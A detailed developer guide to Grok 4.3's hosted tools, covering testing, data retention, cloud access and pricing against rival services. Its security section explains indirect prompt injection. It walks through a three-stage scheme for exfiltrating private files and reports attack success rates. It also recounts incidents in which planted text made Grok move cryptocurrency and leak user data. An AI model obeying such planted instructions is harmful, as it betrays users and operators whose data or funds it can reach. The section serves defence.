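| 3 | Another company's search and page reader, as client-side functions | Whether other tools do better |

All three runs need the same reasoning setting and instructions. The questions should have fixed answers, and many should concern events after December 2025, when the model's training data ends. Without these recent questions, the first run could score so well that the tools could add little.

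The turn count that `max_turns` limits restarts after client-side calls, so the same limit would allow far more work in the third run than in the second. The developer's program should count the client-side calls and stop at a similar total.

The model might also find the test's answers online, so private questions are safer. Artificial Analysis blocks websites known to contain the answers, but xAI's filter excludes only five domains per request.

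The test has to include enough questions to distinguish a better tool from luck. Suppose the model answers the same 200 questions with xAI's search and with another search tool. It gets 30 right only with xAI's search, 20 right only with the other tool, and the remaining 150 either right with both or wrong with both. xAI's search is then five percentage points ahead, but if the tools were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 20% of the time.

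The same method works for the other tools. For file search, the developer could load the same documents into an xAI collection and another company's index. For code execution, the model could solve the same problems in xAI's sandbox and in one that the developer runs. The developer could also record the cost and time of each run to see whether a more accurate tool is worth the money and time it takes.

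## Security, stored data and access through cloud platforms

When Grok 4.3 searches the web or X, it reads text that strangers wrote, some of which may be written to influence the model. In a prompt injection, the model follows such text as an instruction. Malwarebytes' *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (2026) compares this to leaving a fake instruction in a document for an AI assistant to read.

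### Prompt injection and two similar problems

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with false information and with misuse by the user. The airline assistant could run into all of them:

| Problem | Example | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A page about airport hotels tells AI assistants to recommend one hotel, whatever the user asks | Someone who wrote text for the model to find |
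| False information | A weather site wrongly reports that the storm has passed, and the assistant repeats it | The site's author, perhaps by mistake |
| Misuse | A passenger asks the assistant to help forge a boarding pass | The user |

Prompt injection can happen even when the user is honest and the rest of the page is accurate. Better sources and training the model to refuse harmful requests therefore do little to prevent it, although the first reduces false information and the second reduces misuse.

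Willison (2025) described a harmless early case in which Grok 3 answered a nonsense word with a haiku because it followed instructions in planted text. Willison called this a classic example of "indirect prompt injection", in which the instruction comes from something the model reads rather than from its user. Kai Greshake and colleagues had described this kind of attack in a February 2023 paper.

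Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) explains that language models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from text that someone else wrote in an email. AI companies therefore add guardrails that look for suspicious instructions and block them, but these don't fix the underlying weakness.

X search makes planting text especially easy, since anyone with an account can publish a post that the model might read.

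### Why combining public search with private files is risky

Suppose a law firm lets Grok search its contracts and the web in the same request. An attack could have three stages:

1. The model opens a web page that contains planted text.
2. It follows the text and searches the firm's contracts for confidential terms.
3. It puts those terms into something that leaves the firm's control, such as a web search or a call to another company's MCP server.

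To leak the contract terms to an outsider, the model would need both file search to read them and web search to send them. With web search alone, planted text could still spoil the answer.

Private files can also contain planted text, because a company's collection may include job applications, supplier invoices and customer emails written by outsiders. It is safer to keep these files in a separate collection.

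Several features of the API help, but each leaves a gap:

| Measure | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without network access | A program sending data out by itself | The model putting the program's output into a web search |
| `allowed_domains` | Web search opening pages on other sites | Planted text in a comment on an allowed site, an X post or a file |
| `allowed_x_handles` | Other accounts' posts appearing in keyword and semantic searches | Strangers' replies in a thread the model fetches |
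| Separate requests | Planted text reaching a model that can search private files | Planted text that the developer carries over from the earlier request |

Separate requests give the strongest protection, but only if they are also separate conversations. If the second request continues the first through `previous_response_id`, the model receives the earlier search results again, including any planted text. It is safer for the program to start a new conversation and pass on only the facts the second request needs, such as a date and a price, after checking their format.

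The developer can also enforce rules outside the model. For example, the airline's program can check that a booking belongs to the signed-in passenger before `get_booking` returns anything, and planted text can't change that check. A line in the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in web pages may help, but the model might not follow it.

On 27 October 2026 xAI added custom moderation controls to the API. According to xAI's changelog, they cover sexual content, violence and profanity in Grok's answers, so they aren't a defence against prompt injection.

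### Investigating an incident afterwards

If a customer reports a strange answer, the developer normally can't see the text the tools returned, because the API omits tool outputs by default. The source page or post may also have changed or been deleted by then.

A developer who expects to investigate such cases should request the tool outputs and save them with each answer. Encrypted reasoning and encrypted tool results can't be used for this because only xAI can decrypt them.

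xAI also offers request logging for individual API keys, which records full requests and responses for review in its console. A developer should check whether these logs include the tool outputs before relying on them. Any saved record may contain private data, so it needs its own access rules and deletion date.

### How well Grok resists planted instructions

xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes a detailed model card for each of its frontier models. Microsoft's page for the model on its Foundry cloud platform, *grok-4.3*, refers to a card for Grok 4.3, but xAI doesn't appear to have made one public. The closest public card is xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card*, dated 7 April 2026, about three weeks before Grok 4.3 reached the API.

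xAI tested Grok 4.20 with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which the model uses tools. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains that malicious tools and users try to divert the model from its assigned task to a harmful one, such as sending an email or leaking private data. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that work.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results for the same test five months earlier:

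| Test | Grok 4.1 without reasoning | Grok 4.1 with reasoning | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: successful attacks | 1% | 5% | 33% |
| AgentHarm: harmful tasks the model didn't refuse | 4% | 14% | 30% |
| Chat: harmful answers after a user's jailbreak | 0% | 2% | 1% |

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model break its safety rules. Nearly all of xAI's chat jailbreaks failed against Grok 4.20, but a third of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. A low jailbreak success rate therefore doesn't show that a model is safe to use with web search.

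xAI doesn't explain the rise from 5% to 33%. The setup may have changed, since xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its production system prompt and doesn't specify which prompt it used for Grok 4.20. Another possibility is that Grok 4.20 follows instructions more readily, wherever they come from. xAI reports that better instruction-following made the model more vulnerable to system prompts that encourage misuse, but it didn't test whether the same was true of planted text.

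The 33% figure applies only when someone is attacking the model, so it doesn't mean that a third of ordinary requests go wrong. But a long research run may encounter several attacks. If each had an independent 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three would work is:

1 − (1 − 0.33)³ = 0.70

At Grok 4.1's rate of 5%, it would be 14%. Real attacks aren't fully independent, because a model that resists one may well resist similar ones.

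#### Evidence on Grok 4.3 and newer models

Microsoft tested Grok 4.3 and found it less safe than the other models it had evaluated and sold directly through Azure, its cloud business. The model was more likely to produce harmful content, and jailbreaks succeeded significantly more often. Microsoft requires customers to use its content filter and to put safety instructions in the system prompt, and warns that these measures probably won't remove all the risks. Microsoft's page about the model doesn't mention a prompt injection test.

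Newer models aren't necessarily more resistant to attack. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 0.73% of harmful requests under jailbreak attacks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports 0.04% for Grok 4.6 on the company's standard set, but a rise from 1.5% to 3.9% on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. Neither card lists a prompt injection test, so developers can't use them to judge whether upgrading from Grok 4.3 would reduce that risk.

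Developers can run a small test by putting a harmless instruction, such as a request for a haiku, in test documents and counting how often the model follows it. If the model never follows it in 60 independent trials, the true rate for that kind of instruction is probably below about 5%, but a determined attacker would try many other kinds.

### Incidents in which Grok followed planted text

#### The cryptocurrency transfer in May 2026

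Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, automatically creates a digital wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. On 4 May, the date in the AI Incident Database, an attacker used a disguised message on X to make Grok issue a transfer instruction. Bankr acted on it by sending the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens.

BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the value at about $174,000 and quotes Bankr, which blamed prompt injection. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr later confirmed that most of the money had been returned, according to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*.

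The attacker wrote to Grok directly, so the case also resembles misuse by a user. Bankr's mistake was to treat Grok's output as enough authorization to move money. A developer would make the same mistake by letting a client-side payment function run whenever the model called it. The program should require a person's approval or enforce a spending limit that the model can't change.

The incident involved Grok's account on X, not the API, and it is unclear from the reports which model was running. The attacker's message was later deleted, which shows why developers need to save tool outputs as soon as the tools return them.

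#### The data leak in August 2026

Researchers at the security firm Adversa AI showed that web content with hidden instructions could make the Grok chatbot leak a user's name, location and chat history. The OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) recorded the flaw as unpatched on 20 August. Ars Technica reported the same day that the attack still worked, although xAI had known about it since June.

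This demonstration used Grok's chatbot, so it doesn't prove the same attack works on Grok 4.3 through the API. But an API request can also combine public web pages, code execution and private data, as the attack did. According to Malwarebytes, the attack used Grok's code tool, so a sandbox without network access isn't enough protection.

### What xAI stores and for how long

SpaceXSI's *Security*, xAI's current guide to handling API data, was last updated on 10 October 2026. The main periods are:

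| Data | How long xAI keeps it by default |
|---|---|
| Requests and answers kept for investigating abuse | 30 days |
| Conversations stored through the Responses API | 30 days |
| Uploaded files and collections | Until the developer deletes them, or until a file reaches its optional expiry time |

xAI encrypts the stored requests and answers and deletes them automatically. The 30-day period was the same around the time of Grok 4.3's launch, as an earlier version of the guide, xAI's *Security*, shows.

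Setting `store` to false stops xAI from saving a conversation for later use. xAI probably still keeps a copy for investigating abuse, because it does so for all API requests unless the customer has zero data retention.

The *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in which xAI promises to delete user content within 30 days after a session ends. The clause allows exceptions, so a company with strict requirements should read the full contract. SpaceXSI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), effective from 22 September, covers personal data that business customers send through the API.

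Since 10 June, developers have been able to create a public link to a stored file, which anyone can open without signing in. The link is permanent unless the developer revokes it or sets it to expire after one hour to 30 days. A private contract shouldn't have a public link, even if the developer plans to share it with only one person.

xAI's rules also don't control what other companies keep. If the model sends a customer's name to a remote MCP server, the company that runs the server may store it under its own policy.

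#### Training on customer data

xAI promises never to train on API inputs or outputs without the customer's explicit permission. It made the same promise around launch.

xAI's promise to API customers doesn't cover every xAI product. In Build mode on grok.com, for example, xAI may use conversations and the apps users create to improve its models if the user has turned on the "improve the model" setting. xAI says it trained Grok 4.1 partly on data from users or contractors. SpaceXAI used anonymised data from the coding tool Cursor to train Grok 4.5. Neither disclosure shows that xAI broke its promise.

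A separate incident in July 2026 involved Grok Build, xAI's coding program. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that a researcher found the program sending entire code repositories, which could include passwords and API keys, to the company's cloud storage. The company promised to delete the data. Grok Build runs on a developer's computer, where it can reach more files than an API request contains, so its privacy settings need a separate check.

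xAI says that it is SOC 2 Type 2 compliant, which refers to an audit of a company's security controls over a period of time. The same question in its guide asks about GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, but the answer mentions only SOC 2. Companies that handle American health records have to ask xAI about a separate agreement.

### Zero data retention

With zero data retention, xAI doesn't write prompts or answers to disk, and the 30-day copy for investigating abuse doesn't exist. xAI advises most customers against it because it disables these features:

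| Feature | With zero data retention |
|---|---|
| Stored conversations | `previous_response_id` and `store_messages` don't work |
| Files | No new uploads, and no attaching files by identifier |
| Collections | Collections search is unavailable |
| Batch API | Unavailable |
| Built-in image generation | Unavailable |
| Request logs in the console | Unavailable |

To continue a conversation, the developer's program has to store the history itself, along with the encrypted reasoning and tool results. xAI doesn't list web search, X search, code execution or remote MCP among the disabled features. It also doesn't mention attaching a public file by its web address, so a developer should test whether that works.

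Zero data retention applies to a whole team and can't be switched on for a single API key. An administrator must delete the team's files and collections before turning it on. A company that needs both zero data retention and collections search could divide the work between two xAI teams, or search its files with a client-side function on its own servers.

Every API response includes an `x-zero-data-retention` header with the value "true" or "false". A program that handles medical notes, for example, can first send a test request that contains none of them and stop if the value is "false".

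Zero data retention also means that xAI can't supply the request or answer after a prompt injection, so the developer's own records may be the only evidence left.

### Identifying users who break the rules

The `safety_identifier` field lets xAI trace a forbidden request to one user of an app rather than only to the app's API key. The developer attaches a code that identifies each user. xAI can cite that code when it contacts the developer, who can then find the user and limit their access.

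The app should assign the code and keep it the same for each user. xAI tells developers to send a meaningless value, such as a hash (a fixed-length code calculated from other data) of an internal user number, and never an email address, phone number or display name. If the internal numbers run from 1 to 100,000, someone could hash them all and find the one that matches a user's code, so a random code is safer.

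xAI's example uses Grok 4.7, but the field belongs to the request formats, including the Responses API and the Batch API, and isn't listed as specific to one model. It helps to trace violations but doesn't block them or prevent the fee for blocked requests. It also can't show whether a user meant to break the rules. If planted text caused a violation, xAI could attribute it to an innocent user, which is another reason to keep the tool outputs.

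### Where xAI processes the data

xAI's ordinary API address doesn't guarantee a location, because the company may move requests between regions. SpaceXSI's *Regional Endpoints* describes a separate address for processing in the United States, but it serves only Grok 4.7 and 4.6. A request for Grok 4.3 there fails with a "not found" error.

Moving to Grok 4.7 wouldn't keep all data in the United States either. The guarantee covers xAI's handling of the request, running the model, safety checks, and the requests and answers that xAI retains. It excludes files, collections and built-in tools, so a web search or Python program started through the American address may process data elsewhere.

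When Grok 4.3 came out, developers could send requests to regional addresses, such as `eu-west-1` in Europe, according to xAI's documentation from 30 April 2026. The current guide describes only the American address.

### Buying Grok 4.3 through a cloud platform

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell access to Grok 4.3, but that access doesn't necessarily include the built-in tools, which run on xAI's servers.

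| Platform | Context window | Output limit | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's API | 1,000,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens by default | Built-in and client-side |
| Amazon Bedrock | 1,000,000 | 131,072 by default | Client-side only |
| Google Cloud | 200,000 | Not listed | xAI's tools not listed |
| Microsoft Foundry | 200,000 | 8,192 | Function calling, with xAI's tools not confirmed |
| Oracle | 1,000,000 | 131,000 in its web playground | Function calling, and xAI's code tool through a separate Oracle feature |

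#### Amazon Bedrock

AWS lists "client-side tool calling" among the supported features for Grok 4.3 on Bedrock, and lists none of xAI's built-in tools. Bedrock accepts the Responses API format, but this doesn't make those tools available. A developer who moves an app from xAI to Bedrock has to replace `web_search`, for example, with their own search function.

Bedrock customers can keep this model's processing within a chosen American region (Oregon, Northern Virginia or Ohio), an option xAI doesn't offer for the model. But if the developer's search function contacts a service elsewhere, the query leaves that region.

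Amazon also offers Grok 4.6, according to AWS's list of xAI models, but the list doesn't include Grok 4.7.

#### Google Cloud

Google Cloud offers the preview only through its global endpoint, so customers can't choose a region. Google's page for the model doesn't mention xAI's built-in tools, so it's safest to assume they aren't included unless a test shows otherwise. The default quota is 100 requests and 540,000 input tokens a minute. Two requests that each fill the context window would use about three-quarters of those tokens.

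#### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft describes the model as suited to workflows with "web search, code execution, and data retrieval", but this doesn't show that Microsoft supplies xAI's versions of these tools. The description also mentions video input, which the model doesn't accept.

The limit of 8,192 output tokens could be a problem for long reports. If Microsoft counts reasoning tokens towards it, as xAI does with its own limit, reasoning about a hard question could use up most of the allowance before the answer begins.

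#### Oracle

Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.3* page lists function calling but no built-in tools. Oracle does offer xAI's code tool through its version of the Responses API, but developers would need to test whether it works with Grok 4.3.

Oracle's web playground sets the maximum output to 600 tokens by default. Oracle warns that Grok 4.3 may not respond if this limit is too low for a complex task. Raising the limit may therefore fix an empty answer that looks like a model or tool failure.

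Oracle hosts some models itself and reaches others through external calls, and it lists which arrangement applies in each region. A company that chooses Oracle to keep its data away from xAI needs to check this list first.

#### Adapting an app to a cloud platform

The smaller context windows matter most for long documents and research runs. A set of contracts totalling 300,000 tokens fits in one request on xAI, Bedrock or Oracle, but a developer would have to split it or search it in parts on Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry.

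A company can also split an app between two services, using its own function and Grok 4.3 on Bedrock to search private contracts, and sending only public questions to xAI's API for web or X search. The xAI request would have no access to the contracts. The program should still check the public results before passing them to Bedrock, because they could contain planted text.

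## How the tools compare with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, like xAI, run tools on their own servers, and all four companies offer web search. Only xAI has a built-in search of X. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools can return finished spreadsheets, PDFs and slide decks, while xAI's documentation describes no way to do so.

Unless the text gives another date, the prices in this section come from xAI on 10 October 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* on 21 November, Anthropic on 25 November and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* on 30 November. The limits come from the companies' guides as of autumn 2026, except for OpenAI's file search guide, which dates from April.

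| | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | $5 per 1,000 calls, including page visits | $10 per 1,000 calls | $10 per 1,000 searches | 5,000 free queries a month, then $14 per 1,000 |
| Text the search returns | Charged as input | Charged as input | Charged as input | Free on Google Cloud |
| Search of X | $5 per 1,000 posts | None listed | None listed | None listed |
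| File search | $2.50 per 1,000 calls to a collection | $2.50 per 1,000 calls | No hosted index listed | No search fee in the Gemini API |
| Storage for searchable files | $0.10 per GiB per day | $0.10 per GiB per day, with 1 GiB free | Not applicable | Free in the Gemini API |
| Finished office files | No documented method | Yes | Yes | Not directly, according to Chen |
| Computer use | None listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

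### Web search

xAI's fee per call is half of OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but xAI also charges for opening pages. OpenAI attaches its fee to searches and mentions none for opening a page. Anthropic has a separate tool for reading pages, web fetch, which costs nothing beyond the tokens. Five searches and five page visits therefore cost 5 cents with any of these three companies. If the model opens more pages than it runs searches, xAI has the highest fees of the three.

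The same five searches cost 7 cents with Google once a customer has used up the free allowance. Gemini can run several queries to answer one question, and Google charges for each. But Google Cloud doesn't charge for the text that its search passes to the model, and this can save more than the search fee.

OpenAI's domain filter accepts up to 100 sites and covers their subdomains, while xAI's accepts up to five sites. The higher limit matters for an app that may use only approved sources, such as a medical assistant that needs the health agencies of 30 countries.

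The companies also offer different ways to limit a search:

- OpenAI's `search_context_size` sets how much material from the results reaches the model: `low`, `medium` or `high`.
- Anthropic's `max_uses` caps the number of searches, and failed searches count towards it.
- Anthropic's `max_content_tokens` caps the length of a fetched page. Anthropic estimates that an average web page uses about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form about 125,000.

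xAI has only `max_turns`, which limits rounds of work rather than searches or page length. Reading a 125,000-token paper once would cost about 16 cents on Grok 4.3, and xAI documents no setting that would stop the model from opening it.

The limits also differ when the model pauses to call one of the developer's own functions. xAI restarts its turn count after the pause, while Anthropic counts earlier searches toward the limit on the continued request, unless Claude ran them from inside a program.

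Claude can save tokens by writing a short program that filters search results before they enter the context window. If a user asks for two share prices, the program might keep only the lines that contain them. The saving grows over a long task, because the model processes the whole conversation again at each step. However, a badly written filter could remove a line needed for the answer.

### X posts and other special sources

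OpenAI, Anthropic and Google list no built-in tool for searching X, but their customers can buy posts directly from X or connect an agent to X's MCP server.

OpenAI and Google also offer special sources. OpenAI's web search includes live feeds for sports, weather and finance, and Google offers Google Maps searches at the same price as web searches. The airline assistant that needs tonight's forecast for Chicago would probably get more from a weather feed than from posts on X.

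### Code sandboxes and finished files

All four companies let the model run Python. Google has offered this in the Gemini API since 2024. The other three differ mainly in what happens to the model's work afterwards:

| | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | No published figure | 1 GiB by default, up to 64 GiB | 5 GiB |
| What lasts between requests | Nothing | Files and variables, until 20 minutes pass without use | Files, for 30 days after the sandbox's creation |
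| Getting a file out | No documented method | Download by file ID | Download by file ID |
| Fee | $5 per 1,000 calls | $0.03 for 20 minutes with 1 GiB, up to $1.92 with 64 GiB | Free alongside web search or web fetch, otherwise $0.05 an hour after 1,550 free hours a month |

Suppose an analyst has the model build a spreadsheet and asks for another column two weeks later. With Claude, the developer's program sends the sandbox's identifier, and the file is still there. With OpenAI, the sandbox expired long ago, so the program must upload a saved copy to a new sandbox. With Grok 4.3, the program has to build the spreadsheet itself both times.

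When an OpenAI model creates a file, its answer includes an identifier that the developer's program uses to download the file. OpenAI warns that nobody can recover the contents of an expired sandbox, so the program should download the file straight away.

Anthropic uses a new, empty output folder for each command, and the API returns only the files that Claude saves at the top level of that folder. If Claude saves a report elsewhere, the developer doesn't receive it but can ask Claude to copy it into the folder. Claude's sandbox also comes with Python libraries for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. It has no internet access, so Claude can't install others.

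Claude can also keep variables from one request to the next, but only with newer versions of the tool and a feature that lets programs in the sandbox call other tools. Without that feature, Claude has to load the data again.

xAI charges for each call and OpenAI for time. A 20-minute OpenAI session with 1 GiB costs as much as six calls to xAI's code tool. OpenAI bills eligible sessions by the minute, with a minimum of five minutes, so a quick calculation could cost as little as three-quarters of a cent.

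### File search

xAI and OpenAI charge the same for searching and storing indexed files, except that OpenAI's first GiB is free.

Google charges for creating embeddings when a developer first uploads files to the Gemini API. Storage and searches are then free, apart from the usual charges for the model's tokens. Developers can control how Google splits documents. In one of Google's examples, each passage has at most 200 tokens and shares up to 20 with the next. This overlap makes a split less likely to separate a number from its explanation.

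OpenAI's tool has an advantage for mixed archives because developers can filter by metadata while the model searches. A law firm, for example, could restrict a question to current contracts. xAI documents its filters only for searches that a developer's program runs directly.

Anthropic's list of tool prices does not include a hosted document index. Claude can search files in its sandbox with ripgrep, a program that finds exact text. This works for an account number but misses passages that express the same idea in different words. A company with a large archive would have to build its own index and give Claude a function to search it.

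### Checking the model's work

OpenAI, like xAI, hides the passages that file search returns unless the developer requests them. OpenAI can also list every web address the model consulted, but its guide describes no way to get the text of those pages.

Anthropic's API shows more by default, including the full output and any error messages from the programs Claude runs. Each web citation also includes up to 150 characters from the source, so a reader can check a claim against the quoted words before opening the page. The quotation can still mislead if the next sentence on the page qualifies it.

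Anthropic encrypts the rest of the page text, so a developer can't keep a readable copy of everything Claude saw. xAI may be better for this, since its SDK has a setting that returns the output of web searches. A developer who needs such records to investigate prompt injection should first check how much text the setting returns.

### Computer use and hosted agents

Computer use lets a model operate software through its screen interface. The model receives a screenshot, outputs a click or text to type, and then receives a new screenshot. This helps with software that has no API, such as an airline's old booking system.

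OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists computer use among the model's tools. Google and Anthropic also offer it and charge only for tokens. Anthropic's standard set of computer controls adds about 4,500 input tokens to a request, its browser controls add about 6,600, and screenshots add more. xAI lists no computer-use tool, so a developer would have to build the controls as client-side functions for Grok 4.3.

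OpenAI and Anthropic also sell hosted agent services, which keep an agent's session on the company's servers. With OpenAI's Agents API, a program starts a session by specifying the agent's model, tools, environment and task. Developers can let the agent search the live web or restrict it to saved copies of pages.

Anthropic charges $0.08 an hour for Claude Managed Agents, in addition to the cost of tokens. The hourly charge pauses while the agent waits for a person. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.58, of which $0.50 is for tokens.

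xAI's API can store an agent's conversation history for 30 days, but the developer's program has to start each new stage of the work. OpenAI can run a single long request in the background and let the program collect the answer later, which xAI doesn't support.

### One task on four services

Suppose an investment firm wants an app that prepares short company profiles. A user uploads a company's annual report, and the app has to:

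1. search the web for recent news about the company
2. find its revenue, profit, debt and equity in the report
3. calculate its profit margin and its ratio of debt to equity
4. deliver the results as an Excel spreadsheet

| Step | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Figures from the report | Yes | Yes | Yes, by reading the file in the sandbox | Yes |
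| Ratios | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spreadsheet | Needs the developer's program | Yes | Yes | Needs the developer's program |

With Google, the developer should test whether the chosen model can use all the tools in one request.

For the last step, Grok 4.3 or Gemini can supply the figures, and the developer's program can put them into a template, as in the invoice example. Setting this up takes more work than asking Claude for a spreadsheet.

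None of the four services guarantees that the model picks the right figures. Suppose a company earned $60 million on revenue of $800 million, a margin of 7.5%. If the model takes revenue of $750 million from the previous year's column, it calculates a margin of 8%, and nothing in the spreadsheet looks wrong.

A public company's annual report isn't secret, so combining it with web search is low-risk. For private records, OpenAI advises developers to run the web search and the record lookup in separate requests.

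#### What the task would cost

The following estimate uses a mid-priced model from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from Google. It assumes that:

- the request starts with 2,000 tokens, and each of eight turns adds 6,000
- the model writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning and answers
- it runs five web searches, opens five pages, searches the report four times and runs two programs
- the cache works perfectly, so the model reads 50,000 new tokens and 184,000 cached ones

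| | Tokens | Tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $0.11 | $0.08 | $0.19 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.20 | $0.09 | $0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.20 | $0.05 | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.07 | $0.07 | $0.14 |

For xAI, the estimate treats the report as an attached file, which costs half a cent per search. For OpenAI, it includes a 20-minute sandbox and assumes that GPT-6.2 Sol supports the same tools as GPT-6 Astra. The table also includes the higher price that OpenAI and Anthropic charge for putting new tokens in the cache, $2.50 per million instead of $2.00. It leaves out file storage and indexing, and assumes that Google charges nothing extra for running Python.

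Claude has the lowest tool fees because Anthropic doesn't charge for page visits, or for running code in a request that includes web search. Google will double the token rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, which would raise Gemini's low total to $0.22. A customer who stays within the free search allowance would pay 7 cents less both before and after the increase.

At 10,000 profiles a month, Grok 4.3 would save the firm about $590 compared with Claude Sonnet 5.5. That saving has to cover the cost of writing and maintaining the program that builds the spreadsheets.

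The result depends on how much of the input comes from the cache. In xAI's Tesla example, only 46% did. At that rate, the task would cost $0.27 on Grok 4.3, more than the table's figure for Claude. Rivals' caches can miss too, and the companies' models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. A developer should run a few dozen real tasks on each service and compare the bills.

The cost can depend far more on the model than on the company. On the same assumptions, the task would cost $0.90 with GPT-6.2 Astra, $0.83 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.06 with Claude Haiku 5.5.

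### Is Grok 4.3 a good choice?

The main reasons for choosing Grok 4.3 are its cheap tokens, its access to X and the engineering work that its hosted tools save.

#### Cheap tokens

These are the standard rates per million tokens for Grok 4.3 and some alternatives:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $1.25 | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| Grok 4.7 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 |
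| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Grok 4.3's price advantage is clearest when the model writes or reasons a lot. Generating 100,000 output tokens costs $0.25, compared with $1.00 on GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5.

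Grok 4.3's price advantage is smaller for work with many tool calls, because most of the input is cached and Grok 4.3's cached rate is twice that of GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. The advantage can also disappear for long documents, because xAI doubles its rates at 200,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges Sonnet's standard rate up to a million. Reading a 300,000-token set of contracts costs $0.75 on Grok 4.3 and $0.60 on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

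Batch discounts also narrow the price gap for work that can wait. xAI takes 20% off Grok 4.3's rates, while Anthropic takes 50% off. Input then costs $1.00 per million tokens with either Grok 4.3 or Claude Sonnet 5.5, though Grok's output remains cheaper.

A more serious objection is that a newer model may need fewer steps. If GPT-6.2 Sol could prepare the company profile in four turns instead of eight, with half the output, its tokens would cost 10 cents, compared with 11 for Grok 4.3. On the same assumption, Grok 4.7's tokens would cost 9 cents. Both newer models would probably make fewer tool calls too.

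Grok 4.3's lower benchmark scores make this plausible, but they don't measure how many turns it needs with xAI's tools. xAI recommends Grok 4.7 for everything except audio, images and video. Both models use the same tools, so a developer can easily run the same tasks on each and compare the cost field in the responses. Claude Haiku 5.5 is also worth testing for a developer who wants the lowest price, because it may do the job for about a tenth of Grok 4.3's token cost.

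#### Access to X

This is the hardest advantage for a rival to match, and for some products it decides which API to use. For example, a service that watches for network outages needs customers' posts within minutes and a model to interpret them.

Posts on X are of little use for most business tasks. The company profile depends on an annual report and news articles, and X isn't a source for the company's debt figures. Posts might reveal complaints about a new product before the next report does, but an X search as large as xAI's sample would cost more than the rest of the task on Grok 4.3.

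A developer who needs to search X can use another model for the main work and send only the X searches to Grok. Pydantic's library allows this. The developer then has to pay and monitor two suppliers, but can use the best model for each part.

#### Less engineering work

Without hosted tools, a developer would need a search service, a program that reads web pages, a document index and a secure sandbox. Using xAI's versions could save a small team weeks of work.

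OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also host tools, so xAI's hosting is mainly an advantage over building everything yourself. For the company profile, xAI's tools save less work than OpenAI's or Anthropic's because the developer still has to produce the spreadsheet.

Hosted tools also tie a product to one supplier's decisions, as xAI's September change to its X search fees showed. Customers of other suppliers face the same risk. On 1 December, Google ended a promotion that had halved the price of two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon.

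A supplier can also change the model. According to Strands Agents, a framework for building agents with models from several companies, xAI silently redirects the names of retired models to other models, so an app can start behaving differently even if nobody has changed its code.

Grok 4.3 is a good choice for an app that relies on X posts, writes long answers and doesn't have to produce office files. For the company profile, Claude Sonnet 5.5 is probably the better starting point, since it completes every step for about 6 cents more. A firm that must have its data processed in the United States can't use Grok 4.3 through xAI's own API, while OpenAI and Anthropic offer regional processing for a 10% surcharge.

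### Switching between suppliers

Because xAI's Responses API follows OpenAI's format, moving a simple text app from one to the other takes little more than a new address, API key and model name. An app that uses tools needs more changes:

| | xAI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | `web_search` | `web_search` |
| Blocking sites | `excluded_domains`, up to 5 | `blocked_domains`, up to 100 |
| Running Python | `code_interpreter` or `code_execution` | `code_interpreter`, with a `container` setting |
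| Searching an index | `file_search` or `collections_search` | `file_search` |
| Searching X | `x_search` | No equivalent |
| Approving MCP calls | Not supported | `require_approval` |
| Running a request in the background | Not supported | `background` |

xAI accepts both names for the code and file tools in the Responses API, but the xAI SDK accepts only xAI's own names. A developer who may want to switch later should therefore use the Responses API with OpenAI's names.

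Tools with the same name can behave differently. For example, an app that moves from OpenAI to xAI no longer gets the files that `code_interpreter` returned on OpenAI, even if its requests still succeed. Tests should therefore check the final output as well as whether requests succeed.

OpenAI's services don't all use the same names for settings. For example, `search_context_size` in the Responses API is `context_size` in the Agents API. xAI's compatibility with the Responses API therefore doesn't help a developer move an agent from OpenAI's hosted Agents API to xAI.

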